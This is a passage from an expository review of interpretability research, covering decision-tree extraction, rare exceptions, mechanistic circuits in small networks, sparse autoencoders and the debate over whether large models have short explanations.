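p = σ(β(x·w + b)),

where x is the input, w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, β sets how sharp the decision is, and σ converts any number into a probability. Each leaf holds fixed probabilities for the possible answers. Training adjusts all the nodes and leaves together, as in a neural network. To classify an image, the tree uses the leaf that the image is most likely to reach.

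Frosst and Hinton trained some trees on the correct labels alone and others with the help of a neural network's predictions, which carry more information than the labels because they give a probability for every possible answer.

| Dataset | Tree trained on labels | Tree trained with a network's help | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% |
| Connect 4 (predicting the winner) | 78.63% | 80.60% | – |
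| Letter (measurements of capital letters) | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% (several networks combined) |

On MNIST, the network's help closed about half of the accuracy gap between the tree and the network, but the tree trained with that help still made four times as many errors as the network. On the letters, the help closed only about a sixth of the gap. These figures measure accuracy, not fidelity, but they imply that the better MNIST tree disagreed with the network on at least 2.45% of the images.

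A person can follow the eight decisions used to classify a single digit, especially since each node's weights form a picture. But the whole tree has 255 questions, each with a weight for all 784 pixels, or about 200,000 numbers in total.

### Why the lower branches are unreliable

Each question in a tree divides the remaining examples between two branches. In a balanced tree, a branch at depth d receives one example in 2ᵈ. Bastani and colleagues trained on 404 patients, so a balanced tree would average about 13 patients per branch at depth five and fewer than one at depth nine. Frosst and Hinton note that the lower parts of a tree tend to fit chance patterns in the data unless the training set is exponentially large compared with the tree's depth.

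Extraction has an advantage over ordinary learning here because the network can label any number of new inputs. An older method, born-again trees, generates inputs from the whole distribution and discards those that do not reach the branch in question. If one input in a thousand reaches a branch, this method has to generate about a million inputs to keep a thousand. Bastani and colleagues instead generate inputs that meet all the conditions on the path to the branch.

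Their trees were also more stable. When they extracted ten trees from the diabetes model, using 20,000 generated inputs for each decision, pairs of trees shared an average of 67% of their corresponding nodes, compared with 25% for the older method. Even so, about a third of the explanation changes from one extraction to the next. They prove that the method converges to a single tree given enough inputs, but that tree may not agree closely with the model.

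Generating more inputs doesn't show what rare patients are like, because the inputs are drawn from a distribution based on the same 404 people. The tree may match the model perfectly on generated patients in a sparse region and still misdescribe how the model treats real patients there.

Researchers in rule learning found a similar weakness in small disjuncts, which are rules that cover only a few training examples. Holte, Acker and Porter (1989) reported in *Concept Learning and the Problem of Small Disjuncts* that these rules are wrong much more often than rules that cover many examples, but that a learner cannot drop all of them without losing accuracy. *Learning with Rare Cases and Small Disjuncts* links these errors to noisy labels and features, missing features and small training sets.

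Weiss and Hirsh measured the effect on data about votes in the US Congress. According to the research summary *Small Disjuncts*, the smallest rules that covered 20% of the correctly classified test cases also covered more than 90% of the errors. If the whole set of rules had classified 950 of 1,000 cases correctly, the small rules would account for 190 right answers and at least 45 wrong ones, an error rate of 19% or more. The large rules would account for 760 right answers and at most five wrong ones, an error rate below 1%.

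So we can sometimes anticipate where errors on rare cases will occur. In this example, marking every small rule as unreliable would flag about a quarter of the cases and catch at least nine-tenths of the errors. Anyone who extracts a tree can do the same, because they know how many real examples reached each leaf.

### The last exceptions in a chess endgame

In a simple chess endgame, a computer can work out the correct result of every position, so researchers can count exactly how many exceptions a set of rules misses. Shapiro's doctoral thesis, *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems* (1983), examined endgames with a white king and pawn against a black king and rook. It covered the 209,718 legal positions in which the pawn is one step from promotion and it is White's turn. The task is to decide whether White can win, and players of international master standard find it difficult.

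Shapiro divided the problem into smaller questions and grew a tree for each, using an interactive version of Ross Quinlan's ID3 algorithm. ID3 grows a tree from a few examples, looks for exceptions among the rest, adds some of them and grows the tree again. One of the nine trees in the finished solution decides whether Black can profit from a skewer, an attack that forces a piece to move and expose another behind it. Of all the legal positions, 6,584 reach this tree.

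| Question, in the order the tree applies it | Positions it settles |
|---|---|
| Can the rook safely reach the a-file or the eighth rank? | 5,956 |
| Can the white king control the square the rook needs? | 31 |
| Can the black king support the rook? | 4 |
| Can the rook renew the threat alone? | 73 |
| Can the rook skewer the white king after one or more checks? | 6 |
| Can the rook threaten a delayed skewer? | 24 |
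| Positions left over, where the skewer does not help Black | 490 |

The first question alone would give the right answer for 6,446 of these positions, or 98%. Getting the remaining 138 right takes the other five questions, which increase the tree from 3 nodes to 13. One of the questions settles only four of the 209,718 positions in the endgame.

The labor was just as unevenly spread. The first version of the rules took four weeks and misclassified 1,918 positions, or 0.9%. Another six weeks, with help from a US national master, reduced the errors to 15. Shapiro then corrected those in under two hours by comparing the rules with a complete database of results, which someone explaining a language model doesn't have.

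The final rules cover every exception, and Shapiro found them clear enough to turn into a teaching manual. They are a counterexample to the idea that an account must leave out rare cases to be readable. They are readable because the reader needs to consider only one small tree at a time. Shapiro also grew 50 completely correct trees without dividing up the problem. These averaged 96 nodes and took about 15% less computation to run, but Shapiro rated their readability as poor.

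Larger trees are not always more accurate. Shapiro grew trees for the undivided problem from the same 61 examples that had been enough when the problem was divided. These trees averaged 154 nodes and were right on only 72% of positions.

The node counts also leave out a lot of complexity. Each question in the table is a small computer program that Shapiro wrote and refined using chess knowledge. One program grew to 55 lines before Shapiro replaced it with its own tree.

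Quinlan, in *Simplifying Decision Trees*, questioned whether a tree too complex for experts to understand counts as knowledge, however accurate it is. Bohanec and Bratko (1994), in *Trading Accuracy for Simplicity in Decision Trees*, proposed starting from a completely accurate tree and finding the smallest pruned version that reaches a chosen accuracy. They argue that a simple, approximate definition can be more useful than an exact, detailed one. Pruning this way is reasonable for communicating a concept, but it makes the rare cases the first candidates for removal.

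### A short rule that needs a million leaves

Some functions are easy to describe but have no small decision tree. The parity of a string of bits, for example, is 1 if the string contains an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. A one-line program can compute it by adding up the bits and checking whether the total is odd.

A decision tree that computes the parity of an n-bit string by checking one bit at a time needs 2ⁿ leaves, or 1,048,576 for 20 bits. If a path reached a leaf without checking some bit, flipping that bit would change the parity but not the leaf, so the leaf would be wrong for one of the two strings. A correct tree therefore has to check every bit on every path, which means each leaf covers exactly one string.

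A smaller tree is hardly better than guessing, because any leaf that leaves a bit unchecked is right for only half of its strings. If L paths check all n bits, the tree's fidelity is

½ + L / 2ⁿ⁺¹.

With 20 bits and 1,000 complete paths, fidelity is 50.05%. Someone who measured fidelity as the tree grew would see almost no improvement until the tree was very large, and might conclude that the network had memorized a million arbitrary answers.

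The extraction method of Bastani and colleagues would not get even that far. If all strings are equally likely, the parity is still odd or even with equal probability after one bit is known, so no first question has any gain. The method stops when the gain is zero, which would leave a tree with a single leaf. In practice it estimates gains from samples, so small gains might appear by chance and lead it to add splits that reflect only sampling noise.

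If each node can test whether the sum of all the bits exceeds some threshold, as a node in Frosst and Hinton's soft trees can, then 21 leaves, one for each possible total, are enough for 20 bits. The reduction from a million leaves comes entirely from allowing a different kind of test in the explanation.

The choice of programming language has little effect on the length of a long description. But decision trees that test one bit at a time are not a full programming language, so the gap in length between a tree and an equivalent program can grow without limit. A huge extracted tree is therefore weak evidence that a task is full of exceptions, unless other explanations, such as the programs some researchers try to recover from networks, are also long.

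### When a network can become a tree efficiently

*Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) studies how much time and data it takes to find a small tree that matches a network's behavior, when one exists. The distiller is given the complete network and a sample of typical inputs, and must produce a simpler model whose output rarely differs from the network's on such inputs.

One theorem applies to a network that implicitly computes a decision tree. It assumes that for each partial path of the tree, such as "over 50 and high cholesterol", a weighted sum of the network's neuron activity shows whether an input meets those conditions. There is considerable evidence that trained networks represent many important features this way, though not necessarily the paths of a tree. If the assumption holds and the inputs are random strings of bits, an algorithm can recover a tree of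 size s in time that grows only as a fixed power of s and the other quantities involved. The best earlier method did not look inside the network, and its running time grew faster than any fixed power of s.

For other kinds of inputs, the guaranteed running time grows with 2ʳ, where r is the tree's depth. That is a serious limit if rare exceptions lie at the ends of long paths. The theorem also doesn't help with parity, because a decision tree for parity is itself exponentially large. Boix-Adserà recovered trees from real networks in experiments, but those networks were trained on data labeled by a decision tree. Boix-Adserà acknowledges that networks can learn functions that no small tree can represent.

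A second theorem concerns the amount of data. When the simpler kind of model can match the network exactly, the number of inputs needed is at most proportional to

log(1/δ) / ε,

where ε is the tolerated share of disagreements and δ is the tolerated chance of failure. This does not depend on how large either model is. The formula is easiest to understand for a single candidate tree. If the tree disagrees with the network on a share ε of inputs, the chance that m random inputs reveal no disagreement is (1 − ε)ᵐ. To be 99% sure of catching a tree that disagrees on 1% of inputs, a researcher needs about 460 of them. For a tree that disagrees on one in a million, the number rises to about 4.6 million. Random testing thus establishes average fidelity cheaply, but it becomes expensive for exactly the cases that worry Hendrycks and Hiscott.

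If no small tree matches the network exactly, the distiller can only look for the best approximation. Boix-Adserà notes that this can take far more data, and that in some settings no finite number of inputs is enough.

### A tree that refers unfamiliar cases back

A decision tree does not have to cover every case if something else can handle the rest. *Teaching a Tree to Recover* (Ceder, Freitag and Åkesson, 2026) tests this with a simulated warehouse robot that tends to freeze when it meets an obstacle missing from its map. Every two seconds, a supervisor reads a status report and decides whether the robot should carry on, wait, turn, plan a new route or call a human. At first a language model, GPT-6 Luna, makes these decisions, and a program gradually turns its answers into rules in the tree.

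The tree sorts reports by 13 features, such as how long the robot has stood still and whether the obstacle is moving. New rules are general and usually depend on only a few features. If the language model later gives a different answer for a report that a rule covers, the program finds the first feature on which the two reports differ and splits the rule there. The tree may use a rule only after the language model has confirmed it in two separate episodes. When no trusted rule fits, or the language model keeps contradicting the rules in some part of the tree, the program sends the report back to the language model. People can print the tree and check it, because its thresholds are the same ones the researchers wrote into their instructions.

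Some rules worked well enough in common cases that their faults were easy to miss. In every run, the learned tree made the robot wait whenever a moving obstacle blocked its way. Pedestrians usually walk on, so waiting seemed to work. But many of these waits were unnecessary, and if the obstacle never left, the robot waited until time ran out instead of calling a human.

To find such rules, Ceder and colleagues reran each episode in the simulator with one of the supervisor's interventions removed and checked whether the robot did worse. The program retired a rule once ten of its interventions were found to be unnecessary or harmful and at most one had been needed. It retired the waiting rule at the sixth episode in all three runs. However, in a separate experiment that repeated the same layouts, the language model often proposed a retired rule again.

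During training on 200 warehouse layouts, the tree handled 98% of the reports, so at most about 2% went back to the language model. Calls to the language model fell from 1.8 per episode over the first 25 layouts to 0.1 over the last 25. Ceder and colleagues then tested the finished trees without the language model. They counted a layout as a success if the robot reached its goal, or called a human when there was no way through.

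| Supervisor | Successes on 20 held-out layouts | Successes on 100 further layouts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – |
| Hand-written rules | 18 | 95 |
| Language model alone (three runs) | 15, 16 and 18 | – |
| Finished tree alone (three runs) | 18, 18 and 19 | 92, 96 and 96 |

The finished trees had about 30 rules. Trees built without the reruns, the retirements or a record of past results had about 8 rules and solved 92 of the 100 further layouts. The 30-rule trees did modestly better on the harder cases, although the retirements probably mattered more than the number of rules.

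The experiment is less informative about truly unfamiliar situations. In the final tests, the tree referred no cases back to the language model, and the robot carried on in the 1% of reports that no rule covered. The same generator produced all the layouts, using kinds of obstacle that the researchers had chosen in advance. Referring cases back also works only if the tree can recognize unfamiliar ones, and a new kind of obstacle could easily match an old rule on all 13 features.

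The finished trees did slightly better on average than the language model used to train them, so they are replacements for it in one narrow task rather than faithful accounts of its behavior. They reveal almost nothing about how the model works.

### Using a simple model from the start

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that people should replace black-box models with interpretable ones wherever the stakes are high. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), Rudin argues that an explanation that agrees with a model 90% of the time is wrong about the model 10% of the time, and that an explanation that always agreed would make the original model unnecessary. Rudin also disputes the belief that accuracy requires complexity. When the data are a table of meaningful features, such as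 a person's age and number of past offenses, simple models often predict about as well as neural networks.

Rudin's best-known example is a list of three if-then rules that predicts whether someone will be arrested again, using only age, sex and prior offenses. It is about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary scoring system that US courts have used. If the best available models do no better than three rules, there is no long tail of exceptions that a complex model could predict from the available data.

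In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), Rudin and colleagues explain why this happens often. When outcomes are noisy, many models predict about equally well, and some of them are likely to be simple. Whether someone is arrested again depends on many things the data doesn't record, so no model can predict most exceptions to the three rules. A chess endgame has no noise, so a player who ignores an exception to a rule will misjudge the position.

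More recent comparisons support Rudin on tabular data. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (2025), Kruschel and colleagues compared standard machine learning methods with generalized additive models on 20 tabular datasets. An additive model fits a separate curve for each feature and adds up the results, so a person can see how each feature affects the prediction. The researchers found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. But such comparisons use average accuracy, and two models with the same average can differ greatly on a rare group.

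Data in a table can also be complex. Each letter in Frosst and Hinton's experiment was a row of numerical measurements, yet their best tree reached 81.0% accuracy and the networks 95.9%. A single measurement of a letter's shape means little by itself, and there is probably not much noise to limit the more complex model. A different simple model might have done better than their tree, but the gap is large. Likewise, the meaning of a pixel or word depends heavily on the pixels or words around it.

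Simple rules did well in Shapiro's endgame and in the robot experiment because people had already designed useful inputs for them. Shapiro wrote programs that recognize skewers and other threats, and Ceder and colleagues condensed the robot's situation into about 40 meaningful fields. Nobody has a comparable list of fields for everything a general-purpose language model does.

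## Programs and circuits recovered from trained networks

Rules and trees do best when someone has already identified which input features matter. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain networks without being given those features, and in a few small networks they have recovered the whole procedure the network carries out.

### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a one-layer transformer that had learned addition modulo 113, in which totals wrap around to 0 at 113, so 70 + 60 gives 17. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorized those but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all of the others right too, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

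The trained network does its sums by turning numbers into angles. For a number a, the first layer produces

cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113

and k is a fixed whole number. These are the coordinates of a point that has traveled k × a/113 of the way around a circle. The network does the same for b. Its middle layers then combine the coordinates using two identities from school trigonometry:

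cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

This gives the point at the end of both turns. Finally, the network gives each possible answer c, from 0 to 112, the score

cos(w(a + b − c)).

The score is 1 when c is the right answer and lower for every other c. The network never has to subtract 113, because a full turn brings the point back to where it started. With k = 1, for instance, 70 and 60 add up to 130/113 of a turn, which ends at the same point as 17/113 of a turn.

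With a single circle, the best wrong answer scores about 0.998, barely below the right answer's 1. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied uses five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the scores. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than about 2.6.

To test this explanation, Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's outputs with a weighted sum of these cosines. The loss on unseen sums fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Deleting the five frequencies reduced the network to guessing, while deleting all the others lowered the loss by 70%, so the part of the network that the explanation leaves out was slightly harmful. They also found that the jump in accuracy came late in training, when a penalty on large weights removed the memorized answers. Some of what the explanation leaves out may be remnants of those answers.

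A table of all 12,769 answers would take about 87,000 bits. The five values of k take about 22 bits, and a page is enough to describe the rest of the procedure. Training can therefore find a short program when the task has one, even after the network has memorized its examples. But modular addition has no exceptions, so we can't infer from this result what happens in a domain with many exceptions.

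Later papers have built on this result. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) treats such a network as two competing circuits, one that memorizes and one that generalizes. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric method in networks that produce the answer as an image.

Networks that learned multiplication modulo a prime seemed to use every frequency at once, which suggested a less readable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the wrong choice of mathematical tool. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, with 2 equal to 3², 6 to 3³ and 5 to 3⁵. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add the exponents 2 and 3 to get 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplication thus becomes addition on a clock with 6 positions instead of 7. When the analysis describes each number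 by its exponent, only a few frequencies remain and the network's method is readable again. As with parity and decision trees, much of the apparent complexity came from the language used to describe the method.

### Converting networks into Python

In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) automated this kind of work for small recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry a hidden state from each step to the next. Their method, MIPS, first searches for the smallest network that performs a task perfectly. It then simplifies the weights without changing the network's behavior, and searches for a pattern in the hidden states.

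In a network that adds binary numbers, the hidden states fall into four tight clusters, which represent two bits, the digit to write down and the digit to carry. In other networks the states lie on a grid. For example, the points 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are 0.2 plus 1.5 times 1, 2, 4 and 5. MIPS replaces the states with bits or whole numbers, so that a table can describe each step of the network. It then searches for a short formula that reproduces the table and writes it as a Python program.

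MIPS produced a fully correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model that saw only examples of inputs and outputs, solved 30 tasks but failed on 13 that MIPS solved. GPT-4 Turbo therefore solved 11 tasks on which MIPS failed, so at least 11 of MIPS's 30 failures were on tasks that have a short program.

However, the tasks were favorable. Michaud and colleagues wrote them with simple algorithms in mind and discarded any that their networks did not learn perfectly. A network that gets 99% of cases right through a rule and a few hundred special cases would have been excluded.

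### What a short proof can guarantee

A recovered algorithm can look convincing but fit the network badly. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured the fit by turning explanations into proofs. They trained 151 small transformers to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs. The networks' method is easy to state. Each network gives a number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller one, then copies the numbers in proportion to their weights, so it usually outputs the largest.

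A proof here is a calculation that guarantees a minimum accuracy for one particular network. The obvious proof runs the network on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes a very long time. A shorter proof uses the fact that the network consists of a few separate paths whose effects add up. If the network is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on more varied inputs made from the same numbers, so the proof doesn't need to check them. The shortest proofs use the whole explanation and replace parts of the network with simple approximations.

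| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Quantities left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1 billion |
| Use the separate paths | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Use the whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| The same, without the averaging trick | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |

The networks are equally accurate in every row. The guarantee falls because a proof has to assume the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. A guarantee of 70.2% therefore doesn't mean the explanation is wrong about 30% of inputs.

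The averaging trick in the last row addresses one reason proofs are too pessimistic. When two parts of the network depend on the same number, taking the worst case for each part separately might mean assuming that the number is 3 in one place and 50 in the other. Gross and colleagues separated each part's average effect from its variation, which removed much of this contradiction and doubled the guarantee with about the same amount of calculation. Guarantees were also tighter for networks that matched the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes such proofs as a general way to assess mechanistic explanations, because they reward both accuracy and simplicity.

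Gross and colleagues could not shorten the part of their proof that dealt with structureless error. When they approximated each of several weight matrices by its single most important pattern, the leftovers were small and looked like noise. In the real network these leftovers mostly don't reinforce one another, but nobody could give a short reason why. The proof therefore had to allow for the worst combination, which was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error and made the guarantee worthless. Similarly, a hundred independent errors of +1 or −1 typically add up to about 10 in either direction, but someone who knows only their size has to allow for 100.

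Structureless error is a little disorder on every input, rather than a list of special cases that the network learned for a purpose, so it is a different obstacle from the one Hendrycks and Hiscott describe. It usually makes no difference to the output, but it still matters for safety because a short explanation can't rule out a rare input on which the errors add up and change the output. Gross and colleagues suspect that larger networks will often have the same problem.

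### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

These networks each learned one well-defined task, whereas language models learn arithmetic along with everything else and seem to do it quite differently. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined four language models with 6 to 70 billion parameters on problems such as 226 − 68. The models had to answer immediately, without writing out any steps.

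Nikankin and colleagues swapped activity between arithmetic problems to find the parts of the model that affected the answer. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of 16 layers were enough for most of its performance on a given operation. Most of these neurons respond to a simple numerical pattern. One is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it makes all answers in that range slightly more likely. Others respond when the first number is even, or when a number falls in a certain range. Each neuron has only a small effect, but together they usually make the right answer the most likely. The researchers call this a bag of heuristics.

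Their program assigned 91% of the important neurons to a pattern of this kind. On problems that fit a given pattern, switching off all the neurons for that pattern lowered accuracy from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. Accuracy on other problems fell by less. In Pythia, a model whose training history is public, the heuristics developed gradually, with no sign of a different method before them.

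A bag of heuristics falls between a short algorithm and a list of memorized sums. If each of the 3,200 neurons for addition has a pattern that takes 20 bits to state, the patterns take 64,000 bits in total, while a table of all the sums with answers up to 1,000 would take about five million. By this estimate, which omits how strongly each neuron acts, the bag is much shorter than the table but far longer than the procedure that children learn. The language model whose arithmetic got worse after Merullo and colleagues edited it may also have had neither memorized sums nor a precise method.

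An account of this kind is also poor at predicting mistakes. Nikankin and colleagues expected the model to fail on problems that too few heuristics covered, but the problems it got wrong had slightly more heuristic neurons on average than those it got right. Those neurons together contributed somewhat less to the right answer. Predicting whether the model will get a particular sum right would more or less require adding up all the contributions, as the model does.

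These findings may not generalize far. The researchers chose the categories of pattern themselves, and Llama 3 processes a number of up to three digits as a single unit, which makes the digit-by-digit method hard to use. A model that processes digits separately might have learned a method closer to it.

### Dictionaries for large models

Nobody can go through every neuron of a large model for every task, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things anyway. In the early 2020s, researchers turned to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activity at one point in a model as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. If x is the list of numbers that represents the activity, the autoencoder approximates it as

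x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ,

where each d is a fixed direction, or feature, each f is the strength of that feature at the moment, and b is a constant. For any one piece of text, nearly all of the strengths are zero. Training pushes the sum toward x and, in the original version, penalizes the total strength so that few features are active. People then try to name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

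The difference between x and the sum is the part of x that the dictionary doesn't capture. To see how much it matters, researchers replace x with the sum and run the rest of the model. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) did this at one layer of OpenAI's GPT-4 with a dictionary of 16 million features. GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% as much computation.

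Gao and colleagues rightly prefer the comparison with computing power to a measure that other researchers had used, which compares the loss from the substitution with the loss from deleting the layer's activity. By that measure, the same autoencoder preserves 98.2% of performance, but deleting the activity is so destructive that even a poor explanation scores well.

Larger dictionaries leave less of a model's activity unexplained, but larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error. Gao and colleagues also found that a curve fit their results better when they assumed that some error would remain however large the dictionary became. They suggest that the activity may contain other kinds of structure, or unstructured noise.

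*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, 2024) examined which concepts a dictionary of features misses. The researchers trained three autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had 34 million features, of which about 12 million were ever active in a sample of ten million tokens. Claude could name every London borough when asked, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them.

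Concepts are often missing from the dictionary because they are rare. The researchers checked 100 to 200 examples each of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Common ones nearly always had a feature, and rare ones often did not. A concept had an even chance of having its own feature when its frequency in the text was slightly below one divided by the number of active features. By this rule, a dictionary would need around a billion active features to have an even chance of including a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

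This is among the most direct evidence of the long tail inside a large model, but it has two limitations. A concept without its own feature may still be represented by a combination of other features. For example, "large city that is not a capital" and "in New York State" together identify New York City. Templeton and colleagues also trained the autoencoders on text much like Claude's own training data, so they could not tell whether features for rare concepts were missing because those concepts were rare in Claude's training data or because they were rare in the autoencoders' training data.

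Explaining a single step is easier than reading the whole dictionary, because fewer than 300 features are active on an average token. Naming 300 features out of 12 million still takes about 5,000 bits, not counting their strengths. That is over 600 bytes, about the length of the paragraph that Hendrycks and Hiscott allow for explaining the entire model, and it describes only one token at one layer. A few features often have most of the effect on the output, so a useful explanation can be much shorter, but it then leaves out the small contributions that added up to the right answer in Nikankin and colleagues' experiments.

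Feature names have exceptions too. One feature responds most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, but it also responds weakly to other San Francisco landmarks and related things. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that when this feature is active, the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge, so the name gives "a false sense of security". Templeton and colleagues had already argued that the strongest activations have the most influence on the model's behavior. Both points can be true, but the second is about typical influence, and a rare failure could depend on a weak activation in an unusual context.

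Gao and colleagues found a similar problem with automatically generated explanations of features. One feature was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet an older scoring method gave a high score to the explanation that it responds to "stop". Overly broad explanations become a more serious problem as dictionaries grow and features become more specific.

### Networks trained to be readable

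Another approach is to train the network differently so that its circuits are easier to separate. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

They then took 20 simple coding tasks and removed as much of the network as they could without losing the ability to do each one. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary transformer that predicts text equally well. One circuit, with 12 components and 9 connections, closes quoted text with the matching single or double quotation mark. Two neurons detect the opening mark and its type, and a later part of the network copies the type from that mark's position in the text.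 Performance on the task barely changed when they deleted everything outside the circuit, but collapsed when they deleted the circuit itself.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It marks every opening bracket, averages the marks over all the text so far, and outputs two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Anyone who understands this can predict that the model should fail to close long nested lists properly, because the average falls as the text gets longer. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 100 give 0.02, which is less than the 0.1 that a single bracket gives among 10. When the researchers tested this, the full model did fail on long lists, as did ordinary transformers of similar ability.

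This result counts against the claim that a short explanation cannot predict edge cases. The one-sentence explanation predicted a failure on unusual inputs because the failure followed from the rule. It could not have predicted a failure caused by something outside the circuit.

The evidence is still narrow. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues examined three circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple, and spent about a day on each. In the standard test, a circuit only had to reach a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The researchers could make circuits as accurate as they liked, but only by adding connections, so the trade-off between length and accuracy remained.

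Sparse networks are also very inefficient to train and run. In a network of a given size, more zero weights make the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. A larger network with the same number of nonzero weights has simpler circuits and better predictions, but the researchers could not keep networks readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. In preliminary work, they have also trained a sparse network alongside an ordinary one, with connections that translate between the two, hoping to use the sparse network to explain the ordinary one.

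*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends this work to single weights. It reports that people can explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models, far more than in ordinary models. A weight can take part in several circuits and do something different in each, so an explanation based on one task may not hold for another.

For ordinary models, some researchers now decompose the weights instead of the activations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* presents a method that searches for short descriptions of the weights each forward pass uses, and *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) is another attempt. Decomposing the weights may avoid a weakness of sparse autoencoders, which describe what is active at one point in the model but not how the model computed it. But if the model uses different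 components for different inputs, the full list of components could still be very long.

Small networks are not always easy to understand either. The Alignment Research Center released AlgZoo, a collection of small networks trained on simple algorithmic tasks, as a challenge for interpretability. It included networks that nobody had fully explained. Such networks are too small to store a long list of facts about the world, so if they are hard to explain, stored exceptions cannot be the main reason.

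### Rare inputs or every input

Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument implies that the omissions in an explanation should mostly affect rare inputs, rather than affect every input a little. Average loss cannot distinguish these cases. Suppose that replacing part of a model with its explanation raises the average loss by 0.1 nats per token. The explanation might lower the probability of every correct token by about 10%. Or it might omit something specific that the model needs on only 1% of tokens and change nothing on the rest. The loss on that 1% would then rise by 10 nats, which makes the correct token about 22,000 times less likely.

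The GPT-4 result is an average of this kind. It is equivalent to a large reduction in training, but it does not show whether GPT-4 lost rare knowledge or became worse at everything. Breaking down the added loss by how common each subject is would help distinguish the two. The missing London boroughs suggest that rare concepts suffer more, but Templeton and colleagues counted features with recognizable names. They did not measure how badly Claude would handle a borough without a feature if it had to rely on the dictionary.

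The unexplained parts of small networks have different effects. In the modular addition network, the unexplained part slightly harmed performance overall. The networks that pick the largest of four numbers have two kinds of unexplained behavior: structureless error, which affects every input, and an exception to the copying rule. For roughly the seven smallest numbers, the copying part of the network does not reliably favor the number it should copy. This matters only when all four numbers are that small, which is true of about 0.012% of inputs (some 2,000 out of 16.8 million).

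Someone explaining these networks can add that the copying rule may not hold when every number is below seven. The exceptions are rare, but they cluster among these inputs, so one clause is enough to describe where they occur. Such a warning is much harder to write for structureless error or a bag of heuristics, where no simple feature of the input marks the cases that will go wrong.

### Two readings of the record

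Hendrycks and Hiscott see the history of the field as a series of disappointments. Besides the studies of BERT and Chinchilla, their AI Frontiers essay cites images that were supposed to show what a single neuron detects, although neurons often respond to several unrelated things. It also cites maps of the parts of a picture that matter to a network, some of which barely changed when researchers randomized layers of the network. Their most recent example is sparse autoencoders, which Google DeepMind gave lower priority in March 2025 after disappointing results, including a test in which a simple baseline was better at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns on interpretability "roughly nonexistent" and want fewer resources to go to its mechanistic branch.

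The essay fairly describes how little these methods had done for large models by then, but it is weaker evidence that short explanations are impossible. A baseline that detects harmful intent better than an autoencoder is itself a simple way to read the model's activity, so its success suggests that something about harmful intent is fairly easy to read. The essay also came out before the weight-sparse models and the prediction about long lists.

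Dmitry Vaintrob, a mathematician who works on interpretability, has replied to the blanket arguments against the field in an earlier post, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. The reply was not aimed at Hendrycks and Hiscott, but it covers some of the same ground. Vaintrob deliberately sets a low bar, arguing that describing a plausible future in which interpretability helps is enough to refute the claim that it almost never does.

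Vaintrob concedes that a network could in principle hide deception so well that no inspection would find it. But the same kind of theorem rules out verifying arbitrary programs, and engineers still verify important programs that people have written. Trained networks are also a special class, and Vaintrob expects them to be far less obscure than the worst case. Vaintrob also agrees that understanding an AI down to the last neuron is neither likely nor desirable.

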